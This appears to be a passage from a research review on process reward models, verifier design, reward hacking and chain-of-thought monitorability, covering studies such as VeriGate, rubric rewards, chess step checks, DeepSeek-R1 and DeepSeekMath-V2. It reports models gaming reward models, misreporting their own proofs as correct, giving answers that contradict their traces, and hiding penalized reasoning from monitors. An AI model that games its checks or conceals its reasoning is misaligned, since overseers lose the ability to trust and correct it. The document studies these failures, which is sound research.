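The experiments support the conclusion that each PRM has large gaps in the errors it catches, and that a model trained on its scores learns to exploit them. Tiwari and colleagues go further and conclude that current PRMs detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. That is too strong, because each PRM caught some errors that don't affect fluency.

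One possible remedy for gaps in a PRM is to train it on the errors it misses. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to write errors that the PRM misses while the PRM learns to catch them. They report accuracy 3.4 points higher than with the best other PRM, and 5.3 points higher on unfamiliar kinds of task. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers in mathematics and engineering, reports that verifiers with better benchmark scores gave higher and steadier rewards during training. But rewards also rise when a model exploits its verifier's mistakes, so they need to be checked against accuracy.

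### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

Another approach lets the answer key overrule the PRM. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) starts from a weakness of GRPO, a common training method that compares several solutions to the same problem. GRPO makes better-than-average solutions more likely and the others less likely. If every answer is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. Before training, the two models in the study gave only wrong answers to 42–46% of MATH problems.

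VeriGate uses the PRM only for problems where every answer the model gives is wrong. If some answers are right and others are wrong, the reward depends only on whether each answer is correct. If all are right, the model has nothing to learn from comparing them, and the PRM stays off. When the PRM is on, each step's reward is the sum of its own score and all later scores, compared with the average for that problem.

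If the model finds a phrase that raises every sum of step scores by the same amount, comparing each sum with the average cancels the gain, because the average rises too. But the comparison doesn't remove the reward for extra steps. If every step scores 0.9, the first step earns 9 in a ten-step solution and 4.5 in a five-step one, so the longer solution's first step still gets more reward after the average is subtracted.

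That makes the gate important, and the team's own comparison shows how much it does. These are averages over six mathematics tests for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, calculated from their results:

| Reward | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| One PRM score per solution | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step rewards | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Rewarding only the final answer gives 24.8%. The gate accounts for most of the difference between a harmful PRM reward and a helpful one, and the more elaborate step rewards add about one percentage point.

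Agrawal and colleagues report overall gains of about 20% for the small model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. About 70% of the larger model's 12% gain comes from AIME, where it solved three problems instead of two.

They also recorded PRM scores and accuracy together, including the score from a second PRM that played no part in training. Here are their figures next to those of Tiwari and colleagues:

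| Training | Score from the training PRM | Score from another PRM | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM only (Tiwari and colleagues) | above 0.9 | – | below 4% |
| PRM only (Agrawal and colleagues) | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The second row is a clear case of gaming. The solutions are as accurate as VeriGate's, but the training PRM rates them far higher and the other PRM rates them far lower. A second PRM is therefore useful for detecting gaming. Agrawal and colleagues also take VeriGate's 0.14 as a sign of better reasoning. This is weak evidence because the second PRM, Math-Shepherd's, did very poorly at finding wrong steps in solutions with right answers.

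When some answers are right, VeriGate also rewards all the right ones equally, including those with flawed steps. Posterior-GRPO, a method for writing code, has the opposite gate. It rewards good reasoning only if the final program is correct, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). The model therefore gets no reward for persuasive reasoning that ends in a wrong program, and correct programs with sound reasoning are favoured over those without it. However, this gate doesn't help with problems that the model never solves.

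### Miracle steps and the limits of answer rewards

A model can also exploit a reward that checks only the final answer, because a solution with wrong steps and a right answer earns full reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists such solutions among the common forms of reward hacking, along with repetition and steps that are too few or too short. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, a model trained on answer rewards without worked solutions had by far the most wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer.

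In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a reward for right answers and sorted the flaws in its solutions that reached the right answer into six types. The most common was a missing condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero. Another was the *miracle step*, where the model jumps to a correct result without a valid derivation.

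In one problem, the model has to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy a complicated equation. It tries f(n) = n with g(n) = n, then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n, and both fail. It then writes down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without explaining where it came from. It checks the case n = 1 and declares the pair the only solution.

#### Where the answers come from

The team suspected that the model already had the answer, so they had it respond without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 33–73% of problems, depending on the test set. The figure was 83% for problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% for those whose solutions had other flaws.

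Luck can't explain this, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues think memorized answers from earlier training are a likely contributor. The difference between 83% and 63% fits that, though they acknowledge that it is only a correlation. The candidate answers also tend to fall in a plausible range for each problem, so in some cases the model may be making good estimates from the question. Either way, the model can reach the answer without using the written steps, and an answer reward reinforces this as much as a real derivation.

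#### Rewards from a marking scheme

Their remedy is a *rubric reward*. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a marking scheme for each problem, with criteria aimed at the six types of flaw. For example, a scheme may require the solution to check a theorem's conditions or to prove a pattern rather than just test it on a few cases. A small model trained on Gemini's marks then gives the solution a score from 0 to 10 based on the scheme. This score replaces the answer reward. Splitting steps doesn't raise it, because it covers the whole solution.

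The team measured the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning, as judged by Gemini. On AIME 2024, this was 26.7% after training with answer rewards and 62.6% after training with rubric rewards. When right answers counted regardless of the reasoning, the shares were about 58% and 84%, calculated from the gaps the team reports. So rubric rewards improved both the answers and the reasoning, and the results on three other test sets point the same way.

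Miracle steps fell 71%, from 175 to 50, and missing conditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to longer, more detailed solutions with more room for small slips.

Gemini wrote the marking schemes, supplied the training marks and judged the results, so the trained model could have done well by learning what Gemini scores highly. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human experts and found good agreement and no bias towards the rubric-trained model, which removes much of this concern. The reward still missed some flawed reasoning, which appeared in 17.6% of the correct answers given full marks. Training lasted only 200 updates, whereas the gaming in PURE appeared at update 270. The two setups differ, but a longer run might have exposed gaps in the rubric model too.

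The team argues that the longer solutions aren't a form of gaming, because longer ones were less often correct. This argument isn't convincing, since harder problems lead to both longer solutions and more failures.

### Rewarding claims that a program can check

PRMs and rubric models are trained, so a policy can learn their weaknesses, while a program that checks facts leaves much less to exploit. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on chess, where a strong engine can evaluate almost any claim about a position.

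Kim and colleagues first trained two models on 10,000 example traces in a fixed format. Each trace considers three candidate moves, says whether each one captures a piece or gives check, predicts how play would continue and estimates the chance of winning. It ends with the move with the highest estimate. The format lets a program extract each claim and compare it with a chess engine's analysis. In reinforcement learning, one group then received rewards only for its moves, while the other also received rewards for correct claims, with more weight on the kinds of claim the model was worst at. They call this *verifiable process supervision*.

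| Model and training | Found the best move | Average error in claimed chance of winning | Chose the move it rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, examples only | 21.2% | 31 points | 96.1% |
| + reward for moves | 53.4% | 45 points | 72.1% |
| + reward for moves and claims | 53.6% | 22 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, examples only | 21.5% | 35 points | 97.8% |
| + reward for moves | 54.1% | 73 points | 31.2% |
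| + reward for moves and claims | 54.5% | 29 points | 98.5% |

Rewarding the models only for their moves more than doubled accuracy but made the reasoning worse. The Llama model ended up choosing a move that contradicted its analysis in more than two-thirds of positions. Its stated chances of winning were off by 73 percentage points on average, which is worse than writing 50% every time. The Qwen model also stopped comparing moves properly. It considered 1.65 different moves per position instead of 2.20, often because it listed the same move twice.

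Compared with rewarding only the answer, rewarding the claims as well left the accuracy of the moves about the same and greatly improved the reasoning. Of these experiments, this one gives the strongest evidence that answer rewards can damage reasoning that was previously sound, because the team measured the same model before and after training.

A model could choose its move first and then write the highest number next to it, so the trace would be consistent with the choice without being the basis for it. The engine's check on the numbers makes this harder but can't rule it out. Three language models also judged the reasoning and, at equal accuracy, preferred traces from models with rewarded claims to those from models trained on moves alone. The scores averaged 3.4 against 2.6 out of 5 for Qwen and 3.3 against 2.3 for Llama. The judges may have partly preferred the tidy format, which the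 models trained on moves alone had never seen.

#### The same test on word problems

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. The program checked the arithmetic in each step and whether the final answer matched the conclusion of the trace:

| Training | Right answers | Correct arithmetic steps | Answer matches the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
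| + reward for answers | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| + reward for answers and steps | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

By these figures, answer rewards slightly improved the arithmetic, although the paper's abstract says they made it worse. But the trace matched the answer less often, and in well over a third of cases the model worked towards one answer and gave another. As in chess, adding the step rewards improved the reasoning but didn't change the accuracy of the answers.

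*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines the same weakness with a different test. A second model reads the question and the trace and has to predict the answer, which it should be able to do if the trace supports that answer.

#### Rating clinical trials

In medicine, reviewers rate how likely a clinical trial is to be biased, for example because of the way it assigned patients to treatments. Official guidelines break this into a fixed series of questions, and a decision tree turns the replies into a rating of low, moderate or high risk. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, used this structure for what they call *verifiable process reward models*. A program checks whether the model asks the right question at each stage and gives the right reply. The model earns a reward for each, and another for the final rating.

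They trained Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards and tested it on 1,846 cases:

| Reward | Right ratings |
|---|---|
| No training | 32.9% |
| Ratings only | 81.5% |
| Ratings, and steps scored by a language model | 78.2% |
| Ratings, and steps scored by a medical PRM | 76.8% |
| Ratings, and steps checked by the program | 87.9% |
| Steps checked by the program, without ratings | 40.2% |

Here the answers improved by 6.4 points over rewarding the ratings alone, and by 2.1 and 3.9 points on two other test sets. According to the paper's text, the two trained judges also improved on ratings alone, but the table shows that they made the model worse. The same kind of step reward therefore helped or hurt depending on the checker.

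Without a reward for the final rating, accuracy fell to 40.2%. The remaining reward doesn't depend on that rating, so a model can earn the full reward for its steps and still get the rating wrong.

It is less clear whether the reasoning improved. Pronesti and colleagues report that the model's rating followed from its own replies in 89.5% of cases, compared with 36–51% for three much larger models without this training. They don't give the figure for the model that learned from ratings alone, which would show the effect of the step rewards. The figures for the best model also can't all be right. If 87.9% of its ratings were correct and 75.0% were both correct and consistent with its replies, then 12.9% were correct but inconsistent, yet the 89.5% figure means that only 10.5% were inconsistent in total.

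The program is also less independent than its name suggests, because the correct replies it compares against came from another language model, Llama 3.1 405B, with some checking by people. The comparison is exact, but those replies may contain errors, and a model trained on them will learn the errors. In chess, the reference answers come from an engine that plays far better than the model, and in arithmetic they are certain to be correct.

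Pronesti and colleagues prove that their reward pushes the model towards correct reasoning on average, as long as correct traces earn more than incorrect ones. That condition fails when a model games its verifier, so the guarantee depends on the verifier's reliability.

#### Partial results from agents

Few tasks have a chess engine or an official decision tree to check steps against, but an agent working through a long task produces intermediate results such as files, queries or calculations. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) proposes checking those results and ignoring the surrounding explanation. A separate checker for each field scores every result from 0 to 1, and an adjustable weight balances these scores against the reward for the final outcome.

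If a checker returns nothing, the process reward is zero, so an agent can't earn reward from empty solutions the way PURE's model did. The agent keeps its rewards for good intermediate results even if it never submits a valid final answer, so it can learn from tasks it always fails, as in VeriGate. But if the outcome has too little weight, the agent could also learn to produce easy partial results and never finish.

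## What laboratories report from training large models

Most of the models in the last section's experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The companies behind the leading models train far larger ones for far longer, and almost all the evidence about checking steps at that scale comes from their own papers, system cards and statements.

Readers of laboratories' reports usually can't tell how much the reward contributed to the results, because a large training run is so expensive that companies rarely repeat it with only the reward changed. Companies also choose what to publish, and may leave out methods that failed or keep successful ones secret.

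### DeepSeek-R1: no rewards for correct steps

The Chinese company DeepSeek published some of its failures. It released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with a paper on its training, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Nature* published a revised version that September.

The team first built R1-Zero by training a base model with 671 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question. A solution earned reward for a right answer and for putting its thinking between the required tags, and nothing checked the steps.

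The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates, and a majority vote among 16 samples reached 86.7%. Its solutions also grew much longer. It began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although the training did not directly reward either behavior.

So a large model can learn to solve hard problems without step rewards, though the run can't show whether step rewards would have helped. The training questions also suited answer rewards. The team left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The 22,000 science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a blind guess would have earned the full accuracy reward 12.5–25% of the time.

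#### Why the team gave up on process reward models

Guo and colleagues list PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and people can't label enough steps.
- A PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes compute and complicates the whole process.

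The third reason has the most support from other experiments. Every run by Cheng and colleagues that relied on a PRM alone eventually collapsed. But "inevitably" is too strong, because capping the step scores or using the answer key to override them kept other runs stable, at least for as long as they lasted.

Models can also game rewards other than step scores. DeepSeek also avoided using trained outcome reward models for reasoning tasks. It used trained reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to gaming. *CoT Monitoring* reports that OpenAI researchers' agents found more complex and less detectable hacks with more training.

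The team acknowledges that process reward models are good at picking among finished answers and can help guide a search. But it reports, without giving figures, that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was small compared with the extra computation. It also cautions that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

It is also unclear which models the team used in its PRM trial. The trial dates from the early stages of the project, when the team was also running reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Those models didn't improve meaningfully on AIME. If the PRM trial used them too, it is weak evidence about large models.

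Long traces are also harder to score partway through. Guo and colleagues point out that a model may later revise or contradict what it has written, which makes the final reward harder to predict. They also tried a tree search guided by a model that predicted the final reward from partial solutions. The search could help when answering questions, but they couldn't get the search and the predictor to keep improving each other through training. A PRM trained on sampled continuations has to make the same kind of prediction.

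#### What DeepSeek did check in the trace

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the right language. A comparison with and without this reward showed that it slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable traces. The safety reward model also scored the whole response, including the reasoning. R1's training therefore shaped the trace to some extent, but it did not check whether the steps were correct.

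DeepSeek also filtered training data by answer. After it removed reasoning traces with wrong answers, mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, about 600,000 remained. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these traces and 200,000 other examples scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. This shows the value of a strong teacher, but DeepSeek did not train a comparison model on unfiltered traces, so the effect of the filter is unknown.

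### DeepSeekMath-V2: grading whole proofs

Ten months after R1, DeepSeek turned to proofs, which it had left out of that work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue against rewarding only final answers, for the familiar reasons that bad logic can lead to a correct answer and many proofs have no final answer to check. Their system writes proofs in ordinary language, so a language model has to check them, whereas Lean can check formal proofs.

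#### A verifier, and a check on its criticisms

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults it finds and gives the proof a score:

- 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous
- 0.5 if the logic is sound overall but there are small errors or omissions
- 0 if there is a fatal error or gap

To train the verifier, the team collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The verifier's reward depends on how close its score is to the mathematicians' score. If it gives 0.5 to a proof that they scored 0, it gets half the reward. Scoring whole proofs avoids DeepSeek's first objection to PRMs, because nobody has to divide a proof into steps.

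But a verifier can give a flawed proof the right score and justify that score by citing faults that don't exist. This is a right answer supported by false reasoning, the problem the system was meant to solve. The team therefore had experts rate the verifier's criticisms and trained a *meta-verifier* to do the same. The verifier's reward became the accuracy of its score multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating.

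The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. In the chess experiment by Kim and colleagues, reasoning also improved while accuracy stayed about the same. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the ratings of the criticisms, so some of the rise in ratings could come from gaming the meta-verifier.

#### Paying the prover to admit mistakes

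The team then trained a prover, using the verifier's scores as the reward. When they asked it to write a proof and grade it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they also rewarded it for grading itself accurately:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the prover's own score, and $m$ is the rating of the prover's self-criticism. The table shows the reward when that rating is a perfect 1:

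| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

In practice, the reward in the rows with a false claim of success should be even lower, unless it is already at its minimum, because a self-criticism that misses a real flaw should get a low rating. Admitting a flaw always earns a higher reward than hiding it, and fixing it earns the highest. These rewards therefore encourage the prover to look for faults and repair them before it finishes.

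#### Labels from extra verification

As the prover improves, its mistakes get harder to find, and the verifier needs new labelled examples. Shao and colleagues produced these by running the verifier many times on each proof. Whenever a run reported a fault, the meta-verifier checked several times whether the fault was real, and the team accepted the majority result. If enough of the runs that gave a proof its lowest score passed this check, the team labelled the proof with that score. If no run found a real fault, they labelled it 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

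This works because repeated checks catch more errors, and confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. If a single run catches a particular error 30% of the time, at least one of eight independent runs will catch it 94% of the time. But the runs all use the same model, so if it always misses a certain kind of error, more runs won't help, and the flawed proof enters the training data labeled as perfect.

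In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The team says quality checks found good agreement with experts but gives no figures. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. This procedure carries that risk.

#### Results, and what has overtaken them

The prover beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category on the team's own set of 91 problems. This comparison is hard to trust because the judge was the verifier whose scores the prover had been trained to maximize.

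The competition results are much better evidence, since mathematicians graded the final proofs. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then paired each of the best 64 proofs with eight of its reviews, one at a time, and wrote a new proof from every pair. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds were complete.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
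|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US and Canadian undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

Both olympiad scores are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human score that year was 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model typically identified the real faults in its own work. So passing a strict check of the whole proof can be a very good sign that the proof is right, although the three competitions have only 24 problems in total.

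It isn't clear how much of this success comes from the new rewards, because the experiments don't include a model trained on final answers that got the same search and computation.

Newer models have overtaken these results. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, another proof competition, up from 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which went far beyond any competition problem.

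### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

It makes sense to grade a finished proof, because a reader asked for it. Developers have another use for the thinking that comes before a response. They read it, or have another model read it, for signs that the model intends to misbehave. A model's *monitorability* is how well this works. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call monitorability a fragile opportunity and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

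Penalizing unwanted thoughts can remove mention of them while the behaviour remains. Google found this in a small training run, according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google also had a comparable run in which the graders couldn't see the thoughts, a control that laboratory results rarely include. Neither run was part of training a production model.

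This complicates OpenAI's 2023 argument that rewarding each step has a safety benefit. Rewarding good steps may well produce better ones, as it did in chess. But if the model can learn to write whatever steps a judge rewards, a clean trace becomes weaker evidence about what the model is doing. Checking arithmetic or chess claims should carry less of this risk than judging whether a trace shows bad intentions, though Google's result doesn't test that.

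#### A policy and its exceptions

In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic states that it does not train against any monitoring of the chain of thought, with two exceptions. Filters that could see the reasoning had selected some of the fine-tuning data, which came from earlier models. A technical error had also let reward code see the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes were limited to computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how the model reasons.

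The first exception also occurs outside Anthropic. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a researcher describes rewarding only outcomes in reinforcement learning, to avoid teaching the model to trick a grader, but says that the earlier fine-tuning put some pressure on the reasoning.

The second exception shows that a stated policy is weak evidence of what happened in training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts two other cases: a separate error with Opus 4.6 and unclear priorities with Opus 4. It argues that reading 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have exposed the large error. At a rate of 8%, a sample of that size would miss the error only about once in 4,000 tries. The same check would almost certainly have missed the separate Opus 4.6 error, which affected fewer than one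 sample in 10,000.

Outsiders know about these errors only because Anthropic disclosed them, and a company that reports none may just have looked less carefully. Redwood Research credits Anthropic for its openness but suspects that the accidents aren't the main problem. There may be no sharp separation in a model between its thinking and its response, so training it to write acceptable responses could also change its thinking, even if no grader ever sees that thinking.

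#### What a trace can still reveal

Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. It makes the weaker claim that if information doesn't appear legibly in the reasoning trace, the model probably isn't using the trace to reason about it at length. In one test, replacing a model's thinking with a paraphrase didn't hurt its performance on mathematics problems, so the exact wording doesn't seem to contain hidden information that the model uses. This gives people who check reasoning steps some reassurance, but only for mathematics.

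Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning may not be enough to keep it monitorable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what their reasoning text looks like. Better base models and some architecture changes improved the first ability, and reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could improve the second. The researchers call these measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

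Outside the companies, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, according to safety researchers, OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. A step verifier can find an error only if the model writes it down, so it can catch fewer errors when a model does more of its reasoning silently.
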